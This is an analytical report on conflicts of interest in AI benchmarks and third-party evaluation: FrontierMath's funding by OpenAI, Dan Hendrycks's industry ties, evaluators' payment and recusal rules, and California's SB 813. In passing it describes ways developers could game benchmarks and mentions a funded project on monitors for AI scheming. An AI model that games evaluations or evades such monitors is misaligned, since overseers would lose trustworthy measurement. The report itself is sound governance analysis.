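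Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding. It had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its o3 model on 20 December. The version of the FrontierMath paper released that day was the first to thank OpenAI for its support, but it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Readers therefore learned about the funding only when OpenAI announced a record score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). Epoch did not confirm that OpenAI had access to the solutions until after a contractor complained in January 2025.

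Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access. Epoch later clarified that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name and the details of its access confidential. In that case, the contract does not explain why many contributors heard nothing about a company sponsor.

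Epoch's first account of the held-out set was also misleading. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had not seen the set and that it allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified the 25% score. Epoch then clarified that it was finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but a developer with the questions can still train it on similar ones.

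None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. Besiroglu reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate. But a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that OpenAI could test many small or unfinished models on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. A developer that had to ask Epoch to test each model could not do this nearly as often. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this for o3, but contributors who did not want to speed up AI development had reason to care about the possibility.

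### Epoch's disclosures since then

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now displays a notice on the benchmark's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, disclosing OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Epoch also changed the ownership terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. It named the pilot's funder, Schmidt Sciences, at the top of its *FrontierMath* announcement and promised to sell anyone access to the solution-checking programs on the same terms. When it launched the full benchmark in July 2026, it disclosed in *About FrontierMath* that OpenAI was the only buyer so far and that Epoch alone owned the benchmark. Other developers can buy the same access, which they could not do with the original problems. But while OpenAI is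 the only buyer, Epoch depends on one developer for this income.

By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page listed paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, with the year and purpose of each project. The page gives amounts for most grants but not for company contracts, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The listed grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving total about $47.8 million, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's payments come to 1% of that or 20%. They still have to rely on guesses, such as one commenter's estimate on the original LessWrong post that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build.

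Epoch's funders page also lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026. In June of that year, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch does not say on either page whether the audit led to these changes. A developer that can see the solutions is well placed to find mistakes in them, but it also has a reason to look harder at problems its own models got "wrong". Readers would therefore benefit from knowing who found each error.

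### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

A benchmark author can also have ties to several companies while helping to write a law. Dan Hendrycks founded and runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that publishes research and benchmarks and campaigns for AI regulation. He played a big role in drafting California's SB 1047, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. The bill would have set safety standards and auditing requirements for advanced AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* lists CAIS as one of its three co-sponsors, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action.

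Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security products and launched publicly in mid-July 2024. On 19 July, Pirate Wires (2024) argued that he could have a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to producing the kind of auditing data the bill would require. If the bill passed, companies might buy more of Gray Swan's products, and his shares might rise in value.

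Gray Swan (2024) responded six days later. It took no position on SB 1047, and said it had not designed its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements and would not become a compliance auditor. It also announced that Hendrycks would sell or give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and remain as an unpaid adviser. Hendrycks posted on X that he would divest. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated that the equity Hendrycks gave away was worth about $20 million, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a blogger who supported the bill. California's legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

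Hendrycks held equity in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, while his organisation co-sponsored an AI safety bill. Showing bias would require further evidence, such as a clause that favoured Gray Swan's products over other ways of complying, or a change to the bill that followed the company's plans. Pirate Wires wrote only that a conflict could exist. Hendrycks may have supported the bill and co-founded the company because he worried about the same risks. He later divested, which ended his financial interest but did not settle whether it had influenced him earlier, and he kept a professional tie to the company.

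Hendrycks has advised xAI on safety since 2023. In Time's *Dan Hendrycks*, he said that he held no equity and was paid $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity. SCAI's conference biography *Dan Hendrycks* (April 2025) still listed the xAI role on the same terms.

He co-authored VCT, WMDP and MASK, three of the five public benchmarks that xAI named for its main risks in December 2025. MASK is the only one of the five with a pass mark. These sources don't establish that he chose the benchmarks, helped set the 50% limit or still advised xAI when it published that framework. VCT and WMDP are obvious choices for a company that wants to test biological knowledge, and xAI might have picked them without knowing him.

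A $1 salary removes nearly all the direct financial incentive, but an adviser can still want the company to succeed, and an author can still want people to use their benchmark. Neither interest would necessarily make a test easier, since a researcher worried about AI risk might prefer a harsh one. The more practical problem is that xAI cited the benchmarks by title, so a reader had to look up the authors and then find out separately that one of them had advised the company.

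### Whether disclosure works

Disclosure might fail even when readers see it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having pairs of people estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimator saw each jar briefly from a distance. The adviser could examine it more closely before suggesting a value.

Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate estimates. In the first group, advisers also earned more when their estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when their estimators guessed high, and estimators in only one of these groups learned about this incentive.

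| What advisers earned more for | Mean suggestion | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure did make estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6.00 below the advice they received, compared with about $3.40 without disclosure. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00, which more than offset the extra scepticism. Estimators generally earned less when they knew about the conflict, and advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

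Unlike these advisers, benchmark authors publish under their own names, have reputations to lose, and often release enough material for others to check their work. The experiment also gave advisers no way to turn down the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare*, and more of them avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it. Hendrycks's divestment fits this pattern, although he acted after others had publicised the tie.

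Expert readers do not reliably adjust for conflicts of interest. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, in which reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures rated papers about the same as reviewers who didn't. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) shows that doctors trusted hypothetical drug trials less when industry had funded them, even when the trials were rigorous. Readers may therefore ignore a disclosure or penalise good and bad work alike, because a disclosure does not show how much the tie affected the result.

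These findings suggest that disclosure is most useful before a benchmark exists. A mathematician can then refuse to contribute, an author can give up shares, and a nonprofit can ask for better terms because it knows the contract will become public. Some evaluation organisations also restrict the shares their staff can hold or the payments they can accept.

### What to disclose

A disclosure is more useful if it describes what the funder can do as well as who it is. If FrontierMath had stated in November 2024 that "OpenAI supported this benchmark," readers would have known to be careful, but not that OpenAI had the answers. The table applies six disclosure items to FrontierMath.

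| Item | What readers needed to know | Published by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI commissioned the problems after Friedman funded a pilot | Yes |
| Amount or range | How much OpenAI paid, and its share of Epoch's income | No |
| Access to test items | OpenAI had the questions and most of the solutions | Yes |
| Review rights | Epoch could publish any model's results but needed permission to name OpenAI or share the problems | Yes |
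| Equity | Which developers Epoch, its staff and the benchmark's authors held shares in | Partly, since Epoch discloses that it holds AI stocks |
| Dates | When the contract began and when OpenAI received each batch of problems | Partly, since Epoch gives the years of the work |

A range such as "$500,000 to $1 million" would usually show dependence without revealing the exact price. Dates matter because they show whether a developer had the problems before it finished training a model. They would also have shown whether Hendrycks's time at xAI overlapped with the company's decision to use his benchmarks.

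Benchmark authors can declare only the ties they have when they publish, and they may not know that a developer will later use a score on their benchmark as a pass mark. Because the developer knows which benchmarks it uses, it should list its ties to the authors next to each benchmark's name in its safety framework and update the list when the ties or the benchmark change. For a private benchmark, the developer could disclose who wrote the questions and whether it paid the writers without revealing the questions.

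## Recusal, equity and payment rules adopted by evaluation organisations

Organisations that test models professionally often write criteria too, and several have published rules about their own ties to developers. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio each have such rules, and a group of evaluators has written a joint standard called AEF-1. The rules and the standard are all voluntary. They mostly concern who may test a particular model and on what terms, so they cover testing better than the writing of criteria.

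### Evaluators as threshold authors

METR helped invent responsible scaling policies, the kind of policy that now contains most capability thresholds. In September 2023 it described what such a policy should contain and why it found the approach promising. METR describes its early work as a prototype for tying planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and notes that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. It still gives advice on these policies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists advising on companies' safety policies among the projects it wanted to pursue in 2026. That year it also reviewed how Anthropic had applied its own threshold for automated AI research.

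Helping to propose this type of policy does not make METR the author of Anthropic's threshold, but it does give METR some reason to want such policies to work. Rules about fees and shares do not cover this interest, which could bias its judgement in either direction. METR might be slow to conclude that thresholds are failing, or it might be especially strict with a company it thinks is discrediting them.

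SecureBio has influence through the test questions. It worked with xAI on a private benchmark of restricted biology and chemistry queries, and xAI set a limit of 1 answer per 20 queries. If the benchmark's builders added a hundred queries that every model refuses, the answer rate would fall, and a model slightly over the limit could pass without becoming safer.

Apollo Research commits in its published norms to presenting policy proposals based on its research and to working closely with government bodies. Its co-founder Marius Hobbhahn sits on the EU's scientific panel, which helps the AI Office develop evaluation methods.

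Evaluators may get more of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the approach a company has already selected. That would stop a company from choosing a test it expects to pass, but an auditor's conflict of interest could then affect the criteria as well as the results. Biased criteria do more damage than a biased result because other people go on using them.

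### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in 2025. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and heads governance at Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation. The current version dates from 4 December 2025. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, several organisations have adopted AEF-1, and it includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

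SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it carries out each of the five parts: obtaining enough access and resources, minimising conflicts of interest, keeping control of the analysis, describing methods and results openly, and protecting sensitive information.

SecureBio commits never to accept funding that depends on an assessment's results. It asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges nothing for others. Developers may not control its research, either organisationally or financially. SecureBio discloses in every public report whether it received money, and it also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment.

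These commitments deal mainly with the organisation's income. Shares held by staff or their close family would presumably fall under "other potential conflicts", or under the separate conflict-of-interest policy that SecureBio refers readers to. Family holdings matter because an evaluator whose spouse owns $300,000 of stock in a developer gains about as much from a successful release as one who owns the stock directly. A rule that requires only disclosure would let that evaluator stay on the project. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers would exclude the evaluator if they held the stock themselves, and the EU's declaration form covers close family.

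SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. A developer sees each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but has no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers can tell whether a deletion is serious without seeing the deleted text.

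The required disclosures cover which versions of the model the evaluator could use, for how long, with which tools and settings, and whether this access was enough. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to assess some aspect of a model properly, it has to state this in its public report.

SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before the public release, although the AEF-1 standard indicates that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then received only four business days. The standard lets readers see that SecureBio had a fifth of the suggested minimum, but it did not get SecureBio more time, and the evaluation went ahead. The case was not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10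 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames bargaining power, since companies can nearly dictate terms and an evaluator can only accept or refuse them. A minimum standard would change that if every competent evaluator refused to work below it. AEF-1 does not seem to have had that effect yet, and an evaluator that refuses leaves the public with no outside test.

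### Who wrote it

Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* lists AEF-1's first seven authors in its references. At least five came from four evaluation or auditing organisations: Stosz from Transluce, Charles Foster and Michael Chen from METR, Samira Nedungadi from SecureBio, and George Balston from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for auditing AI developers.

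Some of these employers have disclosed their ties to developers elsewhere. METR discloses that it uses companies' models for free and has social ties to their staff, and SecureBio discloses that some developers cover its costs. A ban on all developer money would have disqualified some of SecureBio's work, and a ban on free access would have disqualified some of METR's. A group with these members was unlikely to propose either ban. Companies that write their own thresholds have a similar conflict of interest, but the evaluators have much less to gain and are also the people most likely to know which terms make an evaluation worthless.

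*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which studies African projects and joint testing exercises, notes that AEF-1 was meant for third-party evaluations of developers' systems and fits some of its cases imperfectly. The contracts behind the projects were undisclosed, so the study relied on what outsiders could observe to assess access and independence. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 closely could therefore still be hard to check unless it publishes the relevant terms of its agreement.

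### Four sets of rules compared

METR, Apollo and SecureBio have each described their own practice. The table's entry for AVERI lists safeguards proposed for the whole field, rather than AVERI's own rules. These proposals come from *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI.

"Not stated" means the organisation's general statement of its practice, or the paper's executive summary, gives no specific rule, though one may exist. METR and SecureBio have fuller conflict-of-interest policies, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives only "some details" of an internal policy.

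| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio | AVERI-led proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer payment | Refuses it | Generally asks for fair market value, never tied to the outcome | Asks some companies to cover costs, never tied to results | Find payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |
| Free access or credits | Accepts both | Not stated | Requests access to unreleased models; credits not stated | Deep and secure access; credits not stated |
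| Equity | Not stated | A financial interest in the developer leads to recusal | Not stated separately | Mandatory disclosure of financial relationships |
| Recusal | Weighs needed skills against possible bias | Required for anyone considered to have a financial interest | Not stated | Not stated |
| Job moves | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Publication | Varies by agreement | Redacts sensitive material; refuses work that would misrepresent its results | Publishes its own report or statement where appropriate | Full or redacted reports, depending on the reader |

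Apollo has the clearest rule on equity. Staff members it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation take no part in that evaluation. They don't have to sell their holdings, so Apollo can still hire people who worked for developers and assign them to other projects.

Apollo's recusal rule has two gaps, at least as published. If an employee owned shares in Anthropic, Apollo would keep them off an evaluation of Claude, but the wording would allow them to evaluate an OpenAI model, where a damaging result might help Anthropic. The employee could also design a general test that Apollo later runs on every developer's models, because the rule requires recusal only from "that specific evaluation". American federal ethics rules leave a similar gap when former employees of AI developers draft general guidance.

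METR's approach is more flexible. It tries to reduce conflicts and, in its reports on companies, discloses those that remain. It says its conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which suggests that someone with rare skills might stay on a project where a person who was easier to replace would have to step aside. This is realistic in a small field, but it allows the most influential experts to keep working despite a conflict. It would help if METR explained each such decision in the relevant report, including why nobody else could do the work.

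METR's first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, were under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* warned readers not to think of them as audits. For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used publicly, according to the copy of its announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic has since waived any right to block METR's publications, though it can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information.

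SecureBio's position is less consistent than its principles suggest. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying TechCrunch) reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results of its narrower reviews at the company. A company that can block a whole report does not need the authority to redact it. SecureBio may get permission every time, but its principles would be more useful if they covered refusal as well as redaction.

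SecureBio has unusually good rules to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that others may have seen, the developer may have trained on them or on something similar. In private evaluations for developers, SecureBio doesn't share solutions, and it reports only summary statistics so that a company can't work on particular questions. OpenAI had far more access to FrontierMath than SecureBio gives developers in these evaluations.

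None of the three evaluators' published statements includes a rule on job moves. Nothing in these documents prevents a staff member from evaluating a developer's model and starting work for that developer the next month.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR can refuse developers' money because it receives large donations from others. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. Its tax filing for 2024 reported $13.6 million in contributions. The new figure is about five times as large, but donors may pay their commitments over several years, so METR's annual income may not have grown by as much.

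In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders housed at TED, committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests of frontier models. RAND (2024) gave only the combined total for the two organisations. In November 2025, METR estimated that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main workstreams. The funding commitments it later announced were almost five times that $15 million total, though METR has since taken on more kinds of work, including investigating AI incidents.

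METR's supporters include foundations, pooled philanthropic funds, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Otherwise, a company's staff could pay for work that METR will not let the company pay for. METR does not mention former employees in its summary of the rule, though some of them may own more of a developer than its current staff do.

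Philanthropy creates a different dependence, because a foundation that worries about AI risk may prefer to fund evaluators who find it, just as a developer may prefer those who don't. METR at least publishes its main donors' names. This dependence matters more than it did two years ago because the sums are larger, and an organisation with $71 million in commitments has plans and salaries that depend on donors' continued interest.

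### Whether developers should pay

Apollo argues that evaluation should grow to resemble larger, established industries, and that companies should pay evaluators fairly. Until a better mechanism exists, it generally asks its clients for fair market value. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

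Apollo has some reason to refuse grants from clients while accepting fees. A contract has a stated task and a price that someone could compare with the market. A grant can be generous without anyone noticing, and the client can stop it at any time for any reason. Apollo is in effect arguing that an evaluator is freer when it is paid properly for a definite job than when it depends on a client's grants.

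METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It considers independent funding crucial to choosing the most promising research and making it as accurate as possible. Fees may affect which projects an evaluator takes on even if they never affect a result. A company is unlikely to commission a test of something it would prefer not to know about, so an evaluator that depends on commissions may never run that test.

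Apollo and SecureBio both ban outcome-based fees, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee can still lose future work if it publishes a harsh report. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and pays an evaluator $500,000 for each. If the developer goes elsewhere after a harsh report on the first model, the evaluator loses $1.5 million over the rest of the year, even though no contract tied its fee to the results. The pressure would be weaker if this client provided 5% of the evaluator's income rather than half, so evaluators that accept fees should publish each large client's share of their income.

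METR acknowledged in one report that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR uses these for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could withdraw this help after a harsh report, just as it could withdraw a contract.

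Free access is still easier to defend than cash. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and paying full price for the computing would give donors' money to the developer without making the evaluator much less dependent on the developer. This argument doesn't cover the tokens METR uses for ordinary engineering. METR could buy those, or publish their approximate value so that readers could compare it with METR's income.

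SecureBio's cost-only payments fall between the two positions. They leave less room for profit, but "cost" could mean only computing bills or also months of staff salaries, and an evaluator that relies on these payments for salaries has much the same problem as one that charges a fee.

The two camps may be closer than their rules suggest, because Apollo presents market fees as a temporary arrangement. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment models in a paper whose co-authors include staff of both Apollo and METR, though co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* favours one alternative, a pooled fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small to meet demand.

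Pooled funding also complicates Apollo's rule on grants. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund, and a copy of its announcement on Longterm Wiki lists projects by Apollo and SecureBio among those funded. Apollo's project concerned monitors for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. The grant does not necessarily break the rule, because money from an industry fund may not count as a grant from any one developer and it went to a defined project. Apollo could settle the matter by stating whether the rule covers funds that its clients help to control.

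### A small pool of experts

A strict conflict-of-interest rule is workable only if other evaluators can replace those it excludes. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at leading AI companies, so low pay alone doesn't explain the shortage, although developers can also offer shares.

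Many qualified evaluators have worked for AI developers. Barnes was at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and previously worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Evaluators who worked for a private company may also own shares in it that are hard to sell. Requiring them to divest could mean asking them to give the shares up, as Dan Hendrycks offered to do with his stake in Gray Swan. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make its shares easier to sell, so its former staff would have less excuse for keeping them.

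METR has disclosed non-financial ties to AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people directly involved in one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Such contacts can help an evaluator learn what is happening inside a company, but they can also make it unpleasant to publish a finding that embarrasses a friend. Recusal is difficult to apply to these ties because they can't be measured the way a shareholding can. A marriage clearly counts and sometimes eating lunch together probably doesn't, but most working friendships fall somewhere in between.

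Recusal can substantially reduce a small team's expertise. For example, an evaluator might have six biologists who can assess a model's knowledge of viruses, of whom two own shares in the developer and a third is married to one of its employees. Recusing only the shareholders leaves four people, and a rule that also covers close family leaves three. If one of those recused is the only person who understands a particular laboratory method, the evaluation is more independent but may miss the danger it was meant to find.

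Brundage and colleagues propose that all auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, which would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply in both directions. The paper also recommends accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit body to oversee them. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation.

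Standard terms look like the most useful of these in a small field, because they don't exclude anyone. If every evaluator required 20 business days and the right to publish, a company could no longer get easier terms by going to a rival. Cooling-off periods have more obvious drawbacks. A one-year wait before a former OpenAI employee could assess OpenAI would exclude that person while their knowledge was most current. A wait in the other direction would make evaluation less attractive to anyone who might later want to work for a developer, when evaluators already can't fill their posts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do these audits, so they would face some of these drawbacks themselves, which makes their support for the idea more credible.

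The same paper suggests subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. Evaluators could also use these arrangements to manage conflicts of interest. In the example of the six biologists, the evaluator could bring in an expert without ties from another organisation to decide how to score the test. It could ask the recused specialist only to explain the laboratory method in writing, then publish that explanation in the report and disclose the specialist's shareholding alongside it.

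## Independence rules in American state laws and federal bills

California has begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into law. On 9 September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets independence rules for AI auditors. Neither law contains a capability threshold or requires developers to hire an IVO or auditor. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor, but the auditor checks them against the developers' own frameworks. Only a draft federal bill would have outsiders judge whether those frameworks are adequate.

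### Verifiers who bring their own tests

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply to become IVOs, which ones qualify, and when to suspend them, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Each applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency can reject an applicant, but the law doesn't require it to write its own tests. An IVO is therefore a threshold author as well as an evaluator, because it writes the evaluation criteria it applies.

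Two competent IVOs could reach very different results on the same model. Suppose one gives the model a single attempt at a cyber attack, while the other gives it ten and counts any success. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% with the first IVO and about 89% with the second. Both methods are defensible, and the agency could designate both organisations. Since using an IVO is voluntary, a developer could then hire the one whose method suits it.

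The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can manage conflicts of interest and stay free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from an assessed company at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that link the payment to the results. It also must not depend on that company for its operations or management. Apollo Research and SecureBio already refuse fees that depend on results, so this part of the law would change little for them. METR goes further and refuses developers' money. Market rates may be hard to determine because the field is small and evaluators rarely publish their prices. Even with the ban on linked payments, evaluators still have an incentive to please companies that might hire them again.

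The law has no specific rule on shares, family ties or job moves. The agency could add such rules when it writes the designation criteria. It must also consider conflicts that impair independence when it decides how to suspend or remove an IVO.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, summarising its methods and describing any change in its governance or funding that bears on its independence. The first report comes at least 12 months after designation, so if a developer became an IVO's biggest client in the second month, the agency might not hear about it for most of a year. The IVO also initially judges which changes are relevant. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but any published version must describe what the IVO removed and why. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to publish the report.

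The agency must convene working groups that give developers a say in the designation criteria. The groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors" as well as AI safety experts. Competing engineers have some reason to expose a test that favors a rival, but they all work for companies that an IVO might assess, so they share an interest in tests that are easy to pass. The law sets no balance between engineers and safety experts, so a group of eight engineers and two safety experts would satisfy it. It also doesn't require members to declare their interests. The agency must report the groups' findings to the Legislature, which gives outsiders some chance to see whose advice the agency took.

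### How SB 813 changed

The bill went through three quite different designs in 18 months. Each changed who would write the criteria or what a developer would gain by meeting them.

| Version | Who would write the criteria | What a developer would gain | Main check on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers, in plans that the Attorney General could reject but not modify | Protection from most injury and property damage claims | The certifier's audit of its own independence |
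| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | Recognition for exceeding the legal minimum | Designation criteria set by the commission |
| September 2026 (law) | Each IVO, subject to state designation | An audit that courts may weigh as evidence | Designation criteria set by a state agency, and annual reports |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first design, which called the certifiers "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If a certified AI product injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

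That protection would have made the certifiers' conflict of interest much worse. A developer would value a certificate that blocks a $100 million claim far more than one that only reassures customers, so it would have more reason to choose a certifier that grants certificates easily. The committee warned in its analysis that certifiers competing for business would have reason to lower their standards, which could start a race to the bottom. It also found few checks on them. The bill would have required the Attorney General to consider an applicant's independence from the AI industry but set no test for it, and the applicant would have audited its own board, resources and funding.

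Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the protection. The April 2025 amendments replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut. They also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules covering certifiers' boards, donors and income from certification. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it, so developers have much less reason to look for a lenient verifier.

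By January 2026, McNerney had turned the proposal into a bill for a state commission on AI standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version, in which the commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with state law and another for systems that went well beyond it. Independent experts could also have submitted standards for the commission to evaluate.

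Two of the commission's seven seats would have gone to businesses that develop or deploy AI. A committee amendment also reserved a seat for an accountant experienced in AI assurance services, who might have profited from the commission's standards. The bill had no conflict-of-interest rule for commissioners, although general state ethics rules could have applied. Still, the commission would have included the Attorney General or a designee, an academic and representatives of civil society and workers, and would have had to publish its standards. None of these safeguards apply when an IVO chooses a benchmark privately.

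The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. That was a fair point, though the commission would also have had working groups. On 24 August, six days before the Legislature passed the bill, amendments removed both the commission and the state standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the removal in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) but still opposed the bill. The Senate, which had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, passed the final one 37 to 0.

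In the same letter, the Alliance complains that the bill gives no real criteria for judging whether an applicant's benchmarks and methods are sound. This is the law's main weakness, and the amendments that the Alliance welcomed made it worse. The Alliance's position is consistent, because it wants international standards bodies to do this work instead. But the dispute over European AI standards showed that developers and their consultants are well represented on such bodies, so the Alliance's solution would only move the conflict of interest to those bodies.

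### Fathom's part in the bill

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes or champions it and often helps draft it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", meaning one of the certifiers the bill would have created. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to have the expertise to qualify.

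The first version would have required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier. A coalition of consumer and technology groups read this as a duty to choose someone even if nobody met the requirements. The coalition also doubted that any organisation in the United States could qualify, "other than perhaps the sponsor". If the coalition was right, Fathom was asking for a law that would give it a state-protected market and give its customers legal immunity.

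Fathom does not appear to have hidden its hopes, since it discussed its qualifications with the committee. An organisation that believes in independent verification might well want to do some of it. Supporters made Fathom's case in letters to both houses, arguing that AI changes too quickly for technical rules in statutes, so the state should set the goals and let outside experts devise and update the tests. A group of academics and civil society experts called this a "third-way" model. Developers also cite expertise to justify writing their own thresholds, but a certifier at least does not sell the product it assesses.

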